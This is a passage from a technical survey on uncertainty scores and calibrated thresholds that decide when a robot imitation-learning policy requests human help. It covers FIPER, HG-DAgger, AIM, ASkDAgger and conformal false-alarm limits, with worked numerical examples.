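When half the demonstrations go left and half go right, repeated samples from a single policy split the same way. Extra demonstrations don't help, because they will split too. If the robot asks for help at this point, the person only adds another example of a choice already in the training data, and after retraining the robot is likely to ask again in the same place.

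Physical contact seems to be a common source of such splits. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* found that samples from π0.5 fell into several distinct options mostly around contact, for example at the start of a grasp, when the policy has to select whether and when to close the gripper.

### What noisy states do to a budget

A small share of noisy states can use up most of a budget. Suppose 90% of states are quiet, with disagreement scores that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and 10% are noisy, with scores that follow one with mean 3. The operator wants requests at 1% of steps. The threshold t must then satisfy

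0.9 e^(−t) + 0.1 e^(−t/3) = 0.01

which gives t ≈ 7.1. In 10,000 steps the robot makes 100 requests, and about 93 of them come from the 1,000 noisy steps. The 9,000 quiet steps produce about seven, a rate of 0.08%. If all states were quiet, the threshold would be 4.6. A quiet state that reached 6 because something was wrong would have triggered a request under that threshold, but now it doesn't.

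In the regression formula, raising the mean score from 1 to 3 takes only 1.7 times as much noise. If σ tripled and the mean rose to 9, the threshold would be about 20.7, and only about one quiet step in a billion would trigger a request. The overall request rate would still be exactly 1%, so an operator who checked only the rate would see nothing wrong.

### FIPER's action entropy

One response is to replace variance with a score that depends less on how far apart the options are. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* introduces FIPER, a failure detector for policies that generate actions by random sampling. One of its two scores measures entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups, however far apart, and high when they scatter.

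FIPER computes the score at each decision:

1. It samples a batch of action sequences from the policy for the same observation and converts them into positions of the robot's hand.
2. For each future step in the sequences, it divides the space covered by the sampled positions into cells. The width of a cell is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in the calibration data.
3. It counts the share pᵢ of samples in each cell i and computes the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits.
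4. It adds up the entropies of all the future steps.

The table shows why this measure can rank situations differently than variance does. It assumes 32 samples, cells 1 cm wide, and movement along one axis.

| Sampled positions at one future step | Variance (cm²) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All in one cell | at most 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 10 cm left, half 10 cm right | 100 | 1 |
| Spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells | about 5.3 | 3 |

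The policy with two clear routes is about 19 times as uncertain as the one with no clear plan when measured by variance, but less uncertain when measured by entropy. Computing the score from hand positions also keeps it relevant to the task, since different joint movements can put the hand in nearly the same place.

Entropy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Two good routes still score higher than one, and three equally likely routes score 1.58 bits. The score also depends on the cell width. With cells a tenth of a millimetre wide, 32 nearly identical samples could land in 32 different cells and score the maximum of 5 bits. Treating each future step separately keeps the number of samples manageable but discards the links between steps, so a policy with two smooth routes gets the same score as one that jumps at random between left and right at every step.

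The score also comes from one model, so it does not separate the effect of noisy data from that of unfamiliar observations. Because noise can raise the score even in successful runs, FIPER raises an alarm only if a second score, which measures how unfamiliar the observation is, also exceeds its threshold. To compute the second score, FIPER trains a network on observations from successful runs to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so its error serves as the score. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds raised average specificity from 0.56 to 0.65 and left sensitivity at 0.92.

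### Subtracting the noise

If each model also predicts how noisy the actions are, the noise can in principle be removed from the score. A network can output both a mean action μ and a standard deviation s for each state. For a recorded action a, its training loss is

(a − μ)²/(2s²) + ln s

Large errors add less to the loss where s is large, but the second term penalizes predicting a large s everywhere. The disagreement between the means still contains σ², as in the regression formula, so engineers have to divide the disagreement by the predicted noise s². In the linear example, this division leaves only the leverage.

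This works only as well as the noise estimate, s. A network that fits every demonstration almost exactly will predict too little noise because its training errors are tiny. In an unfamiliar state, the network has to extrapolate s. A mean and standard deviation also describe only one cluster of actions, so if some demonstrations go left and others go right, the network predicts straight ahead, give or take 2 cm.

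A more general method uses entropy. If pₖ is the distribution over actions predicted by model k, out of K models, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

H[(1/K) Σₖ pₖ] − (1/K) Σₖ H[pₖ]

where H is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty of the combined prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty within each model. In the linear example with the noise known, the difference is ½ ln(1 + leverage), and σ has disappeared.

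If every model gives left and right a 50% probability at the obstacle, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is 0. But if half the models always go left and half always go right, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the full 1-bit difference counts as ignorance. The subtraction helps only if each model has learned both options. Policies that output a single action have no entropy to subtract.

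Disagreement can also understate epistemic uncertainty, because models can all fail to learn the same thing. Young trained eight small networks on a simulated problem whose data contained no information about the answer. They all learned to predict 50%, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as training continued, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The formula would give a similarly low estimate for eight models that had correctly learned that both routes are valid. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) similarly found that independently trained graph networks kept agreeing on shifted data even as their errors grew.

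Engineers can test how much noise affects a score before relying on it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a test for image classifiers that randomly replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels but doesn't change the images. The test measures the percentage rise in estimated epistemic uncertainty for each 1% rise in estimated noise. For a robot, engineers could add random variation to the recorded actions and see which states start to trigger requests for intervention.

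### Disagreement in flow-based policies

Many current robot policies generate actions by flow matching. They start from random numbers and adjust them in small steps, often about ten, until the numbers form a sequence of actions. A learned velocity field gives the direction of each step. Two policies that have learned exactly the same thing may still disagree, with one going left and the other right, if they start from different random numbers.

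*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* avoids this by comparing the policies' velocities at the same intermediate points. Two policies that have learned the same pair of routes have the same velocities there, so their score is low. The squared differences, weighted towards the end of the process, approximate an upper bound on the entropy difference above.

The paper used two-member ensembles to test how well several scores ranked ten simulated tasks by difficulty. Across three policies, the rank correlation with failure was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for velocity disagreement, 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12 for the distance between independently generated actions, and 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29 for FIPER's action entropy.

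Velocity disagreement detected failures with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 72%, 8 points above the best alternative. Its specificity was 81%, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 63%, so most of its advantage came from fewer false alarms, and it still missed more than a third of failures. In tests on real robots, the second policy added 89 milliseconds to each decision. An ensemble of four policies raised accuracy in those tests from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds.

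*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from a single trained policy by treating the weights of its last layer as uncertain. It also identifies a serious flaw in BayesDiff, an earlier method of this kind, which in effect draws new weights at every step of the flow. With T steps, each step contributes a random deviation of size proportional to 1/T. These deviations are independent and partly cancel, so their total variance is proportional to T × (1/T)² = 1/T. If the same draw of weights is used for every step, the deviations add up in a consistent direction, and the variance doesn't shrink as T grows. An engineer using BayesDiff who increased the number of steps from 10 to 100 for smoother actions would therefore cut the uncertainty scores to about a tenth, and a fixed threshold might never trigger again.

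The corrected method detected failures with 79.4% accuracy on nine simulated tasks, the best of the single-policy methods. On another benchmark, ensembles of two separately trained policies did better. Speed is a larger obstacle for requests made in real time. The corrected method took 1.85 seconds per decision with π0.5, and all of the single-policy methods took at least half a second.

### Thresholds by phase, and persistence

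Engineers can also keep the same score but set separate thresholds for quiet and noisy states. In the budget example, thresholds of 4.6 for quiet states and 13.8 for noisy ones would each trigger on 1% of the steps they apply to. Quiet states would then produce 90 of the 100 requests instead of seven.

Setting a threshold for each phase of a task requires a way to detect the current phase and enough calibration data to estimate each phase's 0.99 quantile. Elapsed time is an easy substitute for phase, and FIPER can use thresholds that vary with time. These thresholds produce more false alarms when a policy does subtasks in a different order or at a different pace. There may also be no calibration data for the late part of a run, because successful runs end sooner than failed ones. When *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* tested π0.5 with 50 successful calibration runs, 53% of the failed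 runs lasted longer than the longest calibration run.

Another option is to ignore brief peaks. Disagreement about which way to pass an obstacle disappears once the robot starts to go one way, whereas disagreement caused by an unfamiliar situation tends to last. FIPER adds up its scores over a sliding window. The *Geometry* paper uses a cumulative sum, which grows while the score is above a reference level and shrinks towards zero while it is below. With a reference level of 1.5 and an alarm threshold of 4, a single score of 4 adds only 2.5 and causes no alarm, while a steady score of 2.5 adds 1 per step and triggers an alarm on the fifth step.

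Requiring disagreement to persist before raising an alarm delays the alarm. In one recorded run, the alarm came several action sequences after a pitcher slipped from the gripper. The requirement also does little about noise that lasts, such as a long stretch of pushing in which several directions work equally well at every moment.

### When noisy states are risky

All these remedies depend on noise being harmless, but people may act inconsistently because a step is difficult. π0.5's options multiply during contact, when objects can also slip. If engineers discount disagreement there, they may miss the failures they most need to catch.

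Results from the *Geometry* paper support this objection. The paper's score measures how much the path from random numbers to action bends. The path bends more both when several actions are valid and when the situation is unfamiliar. Across eight combinations of policy and benchmark, the score caught an average of 66% of failures at a target false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 55% for both FIPER and FIPER's action entropy alone. A score can therefore be useful without separating noise from ignorance. The paper's score was weak when the policy was confidently wrong, such as when the policy turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one.

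A user can also clarify a vague instruction in a sentence, resolving uncertainty that more demonstrations may never settle. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 the same images with specific, ordinary and vague instructions. Once they included the policy's internal summary of images and language in the calculation, nearly every uncertainty estimate rose as the wording became vaguer.

In the budget example, the better rule depends on the actual risk in each kind of state. Suppose a request in a noisy state has a 10% chance of preventing a failure and one in a quiet state has a 1% chance, regardless of the disagreement score. The single threshold, with 93 requests from noisy states and seven from quiet ones, prevents about 9.4 failures per 10,000 steps, while separate thresholds prevent 1.9. If the two probabilities are swapped, the single threshold prevents 1.6 failures and separate thresholds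 prevent 9.1. The disagreement scores are identical in both cases, so choosing between the rules requires records of what happened in noisy and quiet states.

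## HG-DAgger and ASkDAgger: thresholds learned from human takeovers and answers

People who supervise a robot label its states and plans as they work. When they take over, they mark a state they judged unsafe, and HG-DAgger computes a threshold from these takeovers. When they approve or reject the robot's plan, they label it a success or a failure, and ASkDAgger computes a threshold from those labels.

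### Doubt at the moment of takeover

In HG-DAgger, the person watching the robot takes over when they see fit, steers it back to safety and hands control back. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) wanted to give people uninterrupted control because frequent switching feels like lag in the controls and leads to worse demonstrations. HG-DAgger served as a comparison in the ThriftyDAgger tests.

The robot's policy is an ensemble, and its doubt in a state is

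doubt = √(v₁² + v₂² + …)

where vᵢ is the variance of action component i across the ensemble. This differs from the disagreement score defined earlier only in how it combines the variances. If steering has a variance of 0.3 and speed a variance of 0.4, the doubt is 0.5 and the average variance is 0.35, so a threshold for one formula cannot be used with the other.

The system logs the doubt each time the person takes over. After N takeovers, the threshold is the average of the last quarter of the log:

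τ = (1/m) (d₍N−m+1₎ + … + d₍N₎), with m = N/4

τ is the average of the last quarter of the doubts, so with 40 takeovers it is the average of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues left out earlier entries because they came from less trained policies, which resemble the final one less closely. They kept a quarter so that the average would not include too few takeovers.

The HG-DAgger paper tests τ on a policy trained to steer a simulated car between parked cars on a two-lane road. The car started in some states where the policy's doubt was below τ and others where it was above. Both groups had similar speeds and headings, to exclude extremely dangerous starts.

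| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below τ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above τ | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were about 12 times as frequent above the threshold as below it, and road departures about 20 times as frequent. Some of the gap may come from the starting positions, which covered a band 12 metres wide. The road was only 6 metres wide, so some cars probably began off it. The comparison also doesn't show that τ was the best threshold, since a somewhat higher or lower one might have separated the states just as well.

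Kelly and colleagues also tested τ with a policy trained on a real car. They divided the scene into small cells and checked whether low doubt matched free road and high doubt matched parked cars or ground beyond the road. Across 40 random layouts, τ was close to the best threshold on every measure. They did not use τ to trigger requests for help, but suggested that later systems could use it to hand control to a more cautious controller.

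An operator who used τ to trigger requests would miss many of the situations in which people had taken over. Because τ is an average, about half of the logged takeovers will usually have happened at a doubt below it. A single high value can make this worse. If the last four doubts were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, τ would be 0.3 and the robot would not have requested help at three of the four takeovers. A threshold at the 0.1 quantile of the logged doubts would trigger requests at nine in ten of the logged takeovers. An operator cannot tell from the log how many false alarms this would cause, because the log omits the doubt at moments when the person let the robot continue.

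### Late and overcautious takeovers

Suppose doubt rises by 0.02 per step as a car drifts, and an attentive person would take over when doubt reaches 0.20. If a distracted person always takes over ten steps later, at a doubt of 0.40, the threshold τ becomes 0.40 and the car asks for help ten steps too late. The person's slow reactions then add a second delay when they respond to the request. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

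Such delays occurred without prompting when people supervised a simulated car in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026). Some supervisors did not react in time, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect people to intervene later as a policy improves and they come to trust it. This would be a particular problem for HG-DAgger, because the last quarter of the log comes from when trust is highest.

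Late takeovers also produce worse training data. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how long the expert waited to take over. Between the shortest delay and the longest, reward fell from 4,165 to 3,343 and the rate of runs that ended early roughly tripled. The expert was a trained controller, and the experiment measured the policy rather than a doubt threshold. For the driving tasks, human supervisors rated each of their takeovers on a four-point scale, from responding to a minor mistake to responding too late. Engineers could use such ratings to remove late takeovers from HG-DAgger's log before computing τ.

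Overcautious takeovers lower the threshold. In the example above, a nervous person who always takes over at a doubt of 0.10 would halve it and cause more false alarms. If a cautious person and a distracted person share the work, the average may suit neither.

The moment of takeover may also be the wrong moment to measure doubt. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They used a separately trained model to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was, and found almost no difference in these estimates between moments when people took over and moments when they didn't. Takeovers instead followed periods when the robot had stopped making progress or lost ground. A robot can get stuck in a familiar position where its policies all agree, and a takeover there would add a low doubt value to the log. People also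 sometimes steered towards a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side, so some takeovers may reflect a preference rather than a danger.

### AIM: a score that imitates the takeover rule

Doubt at takeover is informative only if it is related to the person's reasons for taking over. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, therefore predict takeovers directly. Their system, AIM, trains a network Q(s, a) to give a high value when a person is likely to interrupt action a in state s, and it needs no ensemble.

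The training labels come from states where a person was in control. The person's action gets the label −1. The robot's current action in the same state gets +1 if its squared difference from the person's action exceeds a limit, and no label otherwise. A further training step pulls each score towards 0.99 times the highest score available in the next state. This spreads high scores back to the states that lead to mistakes, so the robot can ask for help before it makes one. Without that step, success on a simulated driving task fell from 82% to 57%.

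The labels depend on what the robot would do now, so the robot's score in a state should fall once it has learned to act as the person does. Disagreement does not depend on the person's actions in this way.

AIM begins training with two runs in which the expert watches and takes over as needed. After that, the robot asks for help whenever its score exceeds the 0.95 quantile of scores in the states it has visited. AIM recomputes the quantile after each human demonstration, using the actions the current policy would take in those states. The robot resumes control when its action is close enough to the expert's.

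Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency. On the driving task, after about 2,000 steps of expert control each, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test drives and ThriftyDAgger's in 58%, compared with 84% for the expert. In a simpler game, where the agent must find its way through a series of doors, AIM succeeded 63% of the time after 400 expert steps, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger after 2,000.

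These experts were trained neural networks, not people. During the opening runs, they took over whenever their action differed enough from the robot's, the same rule AIM uses to label its training data. A person who waits for progress to stall would be harder to imitate. The results show that AIM can learn the kind of takeover rule it assumes, but not how much human effort it would save.

On a short test road, AIM requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock after 2,000 training steps, and not at all after 4,000. Cai and colleagues attribute such declines to falling scores, but a quantile falls along with the scores, as in ThriftyDAgger, so falling scores alone would leave the request rate at about 5%. The decline probably has other causes as well, such as new states that score lower than the old ones still used to calculate the quantile.

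### Asking with a plan

A takeover shows what the person would do, but not whether the robot's own plan would have worked. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) obtains that information by having the robot show its plan when it asks for help. In one experiment, a robot arm receives commands such as to insert the red bolt at a numbered location on an engine block. If the robot is uncertain, it marks on a camera image where it intends to pick up the bolt and where to put it. The person either approves the plan, or rejects it and marks the correct positions.

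The verdict shows whether the request was a false alarm or caught a failure. An approved plan also becomes a new demonstration with little effort from the person. A rejected plan can be useful too if the person relabels it. For example, a plan to pick up a yellow bolt instead of a red one is a correct response to a command for the yellow bolt. During retraining, the system gives extra weight to recent mistakes that the robot made with low uncertainty.

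This exchange requires a pause before each action, so it suits decisions about where to grasp or which skill to use but would not work for motor commands sent many times a second. It also assumes a person can tell from a plan whether it will succeed.

The operator chooses one of three modes. In sensitivity mode and specificity mode, the system tries to hold sensitivity or specificity, respectively, at a chosen level. In success mode, it asks for help only as often as needed for the robot and person together to reach a minimum success rate.

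### From verdicts to a threshold

The system recomputes its threshold at every decision, from an uncertainty score that can be disagreement or another measure. In sensitivity mode it proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a window of recent cases, just long enough to include a minimum number of known failures. The robot experiments used a minimum of 15. Older cases describe a policy that has since changed. (Specificity mode counts known successes instead, and success mode counts both.)
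2. It corrects the older scores for drift. A linear regression estimates how scores change from one episode to the next. If they fall by 0.002 per episode, a score of 0.50 from 50 episodes ago counts as 0.40 today.
3. It fits a logistic regression to the cases that have verdicts. This gives the probability of failure at score u as 1/(1 + e^(−(wu + b))), where the data determine w and b.
4. For each case without a verdict, it draws a label at random from this curve. A case with a fitted failure probability of 5% becomes a failure in about one draw out of 20.
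5. It finds the threshold that would have met the target on the real and drawn labels together.
6. It repeats the draw and the search several times and uses the median of the resulting thresholds.

Suppose the window has 54 known failures above the current threshold and 200 cases without verdicts below it, each with a fitted failure probability of 5%. The draws will add about ten failures on average, for a total of 64. The current threshold catches 54 of them, or 84%. To reach 90%, it has to fall far enough to catch four more. One draw might add seven failures and another 13, for a current sensitivity of 89% or 81%. Taking the median across draws keeps an unusual one from moving the threshold much.

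### Failures that nobody sees

The drawn labels are necessary because the robot gets a verdict only when it asks. If it acts alone and fails, the system has no record of the failure unless something else reports it. Known failures therefore mostly have high scores, and a threshold based only on them will be too high.

The error can grow with each recalculation. Suppose a robot faces 100 failures in each round of training and its threshold catches 60. An engineer who wants a sensitivity of 90%, but calculates it from only those 60, would raise the threshold until it caught 54 of them. Only those 54 would be recorded in the next round, and the same calculation would leave about 49. The measured sensitivity would be 90% each time, while the real sensitivity fell from 60% to 54% and then to about 49%.

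Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released them. In ASkDAgger, the labels are missing for cases where the robot did not ask.

To fill part of the gap, the robot also asks for help at random, with a fixed probability, when its score is below the threshold. At a probability of 20%, these requests would reveal about eight of the 40 failures below the threshold in the example. The system can then fit the low end of the curve to real verdicts instead of extrapolating from high scores.

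The eight are only a fifth of the hidden failures, so just adding them to the record would not remove the bias. The logistic regression can correct for this because, at any one time, only the score and chance determine whether a case gets a verdict. Among cases with the same score, those with verdicts should fail about as often as those without. The drawn labels restore the missing failures in roughly the right numbers if the logistic curve has about the right shape.

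Without random requests, a system can stop learning about its errors. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes this risk for language models in which one check decides when to call a more reliable one. If the first check accepts nearly everything, the system gets almost no feedback about what it wrongly accepted. Checking at random more often makes errors easier to control but takes more of the reliable checker's time.

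### Allowing for random requests

Random requests catch some failures by themselves, so the threshold can catch slightly fewer than the target. Let S be the target sensitivity, T the sensitivity of the threshold alone and p the probability of a random request. The threshold misses a share 1 − T of failures, and random requests catch a share p of those, so

S = T + p(1 − T), which gives T = (S − p)/(1 − p).

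With a target of 0.9 and 20% random requests, T = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Of 1,000 failures, the threshold catches 875 and random requests catch 25 of the remaining 125, for a total of 900. A threshold set to catch 900 by itself would bring the total to 920 and cause extra false alarms.

The formula also sets a minimum sensitivity of p, reached when the threshold never triggers a request, so the system cannot track a lower target. When Luijkx and colleagues set a target of 0.1 with 20% random requests, they measured a sensitivity of 0.2.

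In specificity mode, random requests can only lower specificity, because they interrupt a share p of the successes that the threshold would have left alone. The combined specificity is T(1 − p), where T is now the specificity of the threshold alone. With 20% random requests, it cannot exceed 0.8. An operator who wants at most one false alarm per ten successes must keep random requests to 10% or less, and at exactly 10% the threshold itself must cause no false alarms.

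### How closely the system tracked its targets

Luijkx and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, which contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The system classified 128 images at a time and asked for the correct label when its uncertainty was above the threshold, or at random with a probability of 10%. To compute uncertainty, it classified each image 16 times with different parts of the network switched off. It then averaged the 16 results and subtracted the highest average probability from 1. The researchers tried nine targets, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the three modes and repeated every setting ten times.

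In sensitivity mode, the average over the ten repetitions was within 0.007 of the target in all nine cases. Removing parts of the algorithm had very different effects:

| Target sensitivity | Full method | Without drift correction | Without drawn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.272 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.448 | 0.236 |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.350 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.880 | 0.628 |

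At a target of 0.9, the system without drawn labels missed 37% of failures instead of 10%, even though it still made random requests. Drift correction mattered mainly early in training, when scores fell quickly and uncorrected old scores kept the threshold too high.

A sensitivity close to 0.9 came with many false alarms. Luijkx and colleagues report sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which implies a specificity of about 0.55 at the 0.9 target, so the system asked about nearly half of the images that it would have classified correctly. With 20% random requests, specificity fell to about 0.50, and with 5% it was about 0.56. A threshold can track its sensitivity target well even if the score doesn't separate failures from successes well.

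The digits are also a favourable test because there are thousands of images and they arrive in random order. Robots provide far fewer cases. Luijkx and colleagues trained CLIPort, a system that picks up and places objects in response to written commands, on four simulated tasks of packing objects and putting blocks into bowls. They used a target sensitivity of 0.9 with 20% random requests and trained ten policies per task until each had 300 demonstrations. Average sensitivity stayed near the target on all four tasks.

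The simulated tests measured sensitivity over the last 50 failures at a time. Even if the true sensitivity were 0.9, chance alone would typically move the measurement by about four percentage points for a single policy, so an operator with one robot would need many more failures to tell a sensitivity of 0.9 from one of 0.85. The simulator gave the verdicts in these tests by carrying out each plan to see whether it worked and then resetting the scene. On the real engine-assembly task, where a person gave the verdicts, sensitivity also stayed near 0.9 while the system collected 150 demonstrations.

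### What a weak robot asks for

A target sensitivity does not limit the number of requests. If a robot succeeds alone in a share q of tasks, and the system has sensitivity S and specificity V, the share of tasks with a request is

S(1 − q) + (1 − V)q

The table below applies this to 100 tasks, with S = 0.9 and, for illustration, the specificity of 0.55 from the digit test. The last column uses times from the engine-assembly task, where people took 3.7 seconds on average to approve a plan and 7.0 seconds to mark a correct one.

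| Robot's success rate alone | Failures caught | False alarms | All requests | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63 | 14 | 77 | 8.2 min |
| 60% | 36 | 27 | 63 | 5.9 min |
| 90% | 9 | 41 | 50 | 3.5 min |

The weak robot asks a person about roughly three quarters of its tasks. As it improves, the number of requests falls by only a third, because more successes mean more opportunities for false alarms. Answering time falls by more than half because approving a good plan is quicker than correcting a bad one. The table leaves out the time people lose when a request interrupts other work.

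In success mode, the request rate depends more strongly on the robot's skill. For the robot and person together to succeed in 90 of 100 tasks, a robot that succeeds alone in 30 has to request help for at least 60 of its failures, even if its score predicts failures perfectly. A robot that succeeds in 60 has to request help for at least 30. Once it succeeds in 90, only the random requests remain. In the digit test, the request rate fell this way as the classifier improved.

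Both modes require the most staff when the robot is new or has just started an unfamiliar task. Success mode also assumes that the person's own actions always work. If they worked 95% of the time, catching 60 failures would prevent only 57, and the robot that completes 30 tasks alone would complete at most 87 with help.

### Tracking without a guarantee

Luijkx and colleagues showed that their method tracked its targets in these experiments but did not prove that it will elsewhere. The calculation assumes that scores drift in a straight line and that the risk of failure follows a logistic curve. A sudden change, such as a new camera position, could break both assumptions. If the robot began to fail often at low scores, random requests would reveal some of these failures, but the window would still contain cases from before the change.

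Random requests can support a guarantee if the system uses them differently. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a threshold after each error that a reviewer finds, without fitting a curve. If a random check made with probability p finds an error, that error counts 1/p times, to represent the similar errors that nobody checked. In the terms used here, with a target of 10% missed failures and 20% random checks, each failure that only a random check finds lowers the threshold by 35 times as much as each failure above the threshold raises it. The two movements balance when the threshold alone catches 87.5% of failures, the same figure as in ASkDAgger's correction.

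Gibbs and colleagues proved that the expected number of missed errors, divided by the expected total number of errors n, differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/p)/n

where η is the size of the adjustments. The result requires no assumptions about the scores and allows the AI system to change as it learns, but it does require reviewers to recognise every error they are shown. With η and p both at 0.2, the limit is 0.01 after 1,000 errors. After 50 errors it is 0.2, so a system with a target of 10% could still miss up to 30%. Their tests covered text and images, for which errors are much cheaper to collect than robot failures.

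*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) also weights randomly requested labels, and keeps the error rate below a limit at all times with a chosen confidence. It assumes that every case comes independently from the same distribution, which is no longer true once a robot retrains on the answers it receives.

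## FIPER: a limit on false alarms, calibrated on successful runs

FIPER, a failure detector for robot policies, sets its thresholds using only runs in which the robot succeeded. A working robot produces these runs as it does its job, whereas ASkDAgger needs a steady supply of known failures, which on a real robot can damage equipment or injure people. FIPER uses split conformal prediction to set thresholds that limit the share of successful runs the detector interrupts.

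### A threshold from ranks

"Split" means that engineers train the policy and any scoring network on one part of the data and compute calibration scores on another. If they used the same runs for both, the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, would usually be too low, because a network fits its training data better than new data.

CRSAIL's threshold came from the same method. It is the m-th smallest of n calibration scores, with

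m = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

A new score exceeds this threshold with probability at most α if the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. CRSAIL applied the formula to individual states, which were not exchangeable.

If m is n + 1, no calibration score is high enough, and only a threshold that never triggers meets the limit. The lowest limit that n scores can support is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 9.1% with 10 scores, 4.8% with 20 and 1% with 99.

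For a robot, exchangeability requires the calibration runs and the new runs to come from the same policy, the same mix of tasks and starting positions, and the same definition of success. A new camera position can violate exchangeability. A later section covers thresholds for changing conditions. The limit on false alarms holds however poor the score is, even if the score is a random number, but a random score would trigger alarms in failed runs no more often than in successful ones.

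### One score per run

An operator usually wants to limit how many runs are interrupted, not how many steps. As calculated earlier, a 1% chance of a request at each step could interrupt 83% of 175-step runs. Engineers can limit interrupted runs directly by calibrating the threshold on each run's highest score. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the limit covers the whole run, however strongly neighbouring steps are correlated. However, a 500-step run then supplies only one calibration score instead of 500.

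*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* applies this rule to four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. A network learns how the camera image normally changes in response to the robot's commands, and the score measures how unlikely the actual change is. For each task, the researchers recorded 19 successful runs, took the maximum score of each and set α at 0.05. This gives m = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A new successful run triggers an alarm only if its maximum is the highest of the 20, a 1-in-20 chance. With α = 0.10, the threshold would be the second-largest maximum.

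The researchers then tested the detector on 80 more successful runs, 20 for each task. It raised an alarm in two of them when it used a camera on the robot's wrist and in none when it used a fixed camera. The 5% limit would allow four false alarms on average.

That limit is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. The false-alarm rate for one particular set exceeds x only if all 19 maxima happen to fall in the lowest 1 − x of the distribution. For independent runs, the probability of this is

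(1 − x)¹⁹

This gives a 38% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. Collecting more runs makes the rate more predictable, reducing its standard deviation across calibration sets from 4.8 percentage points with 19 runs to 1.5 with 199.

With so few runs, the threshold also depends entirely on the most extreme one. A run that nearly failed but recovered could raise the threshold enough to miss real failures later. Engineers cannot simply delete such a run, because similar runs will occur in use and the limit on false alarms would no longer cover them.

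### Thresholds that vary over time

A constant threshold has to allow for the hardest moment of a normal run. Suppose the score is usually about 1 but rises to 5 while the robot grasps an object. A constant threshold of 6 would ignore a score of 4 during the approach, even though 4 is very unusual at that point. FIPER can instead use a threshold that follows the normal course of the score:

1. It uses some of the calibration runs to compute the average score μ(t) at each time t.
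2. For each remaining run, it computes |u(t) − μ(t)|/s(t) at every time and keeps the largest value. Here u(t) is the run's score and s(t) is a scale, which can be constant.
3. It ranks these largest values and takes the quantile k for the chosen α.
4. It sets the threshold at μ(t) + k·s(t).

Each run again contributes a single number to the ranking, so the limit still applies to the whole run. In the example, with k and s(t) both equal to 1, the threshold is 2 during the approach and 6 during the grasp. The method leaves fewer runs for the ranking. If engineers split 50 runs evenly, 25 remain, and the lowest limit they can support is 3.8%.

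FIPER also tests a simpler threshold, set separately for each moment from the spread of calibration scores at that moment. This pointwise threshold triggers more readily, but the limit for whole runs doesn't apply to it, because every decision adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Requiring both signals

FIPER sums each of the two scores described earlier, unfamiliarity and entropy, over a sliding window, and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time.

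Let U be the event that the unfamiliarity score exceeds its threshold at some point in a successful run, and E the same event for entropy. If engineers calibrate each threshold so that its event has a probability of at most α, then

P(both at once) ≤ P(U) ≤ α

P(either) ≤ P(U) + P(E) ≤ 2α

The "both" rule keeps the false-alarm limit at α because it raises an alarm only when the unfamiliarity score crosses its threshold. Under the "either" rule, the false-alarm rate can reach 2α if the two scores never cross their thresholds in the same run. With α at 5%, the "both" rule interrupts at most 5% of successful runs and the "either" rule at most 10%. These bounds hold whether or not the scores are independent.

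An engineer who wants the "either" rule and a 5% limit can calibrate each threshold at 2.5%. Or they can divide each score by a fixed scale, take the larger of the two at every step, and calibrate a single threshold on the maximum of this combined score in each successful run. For the "both" rule, they can take the smaller of the two instead. Calibrating the two thresholds separately at 5% for the "both" rule may interrupt far fewer than 5% of successes, and so miss failures that lower thresholds would catch within the limit.

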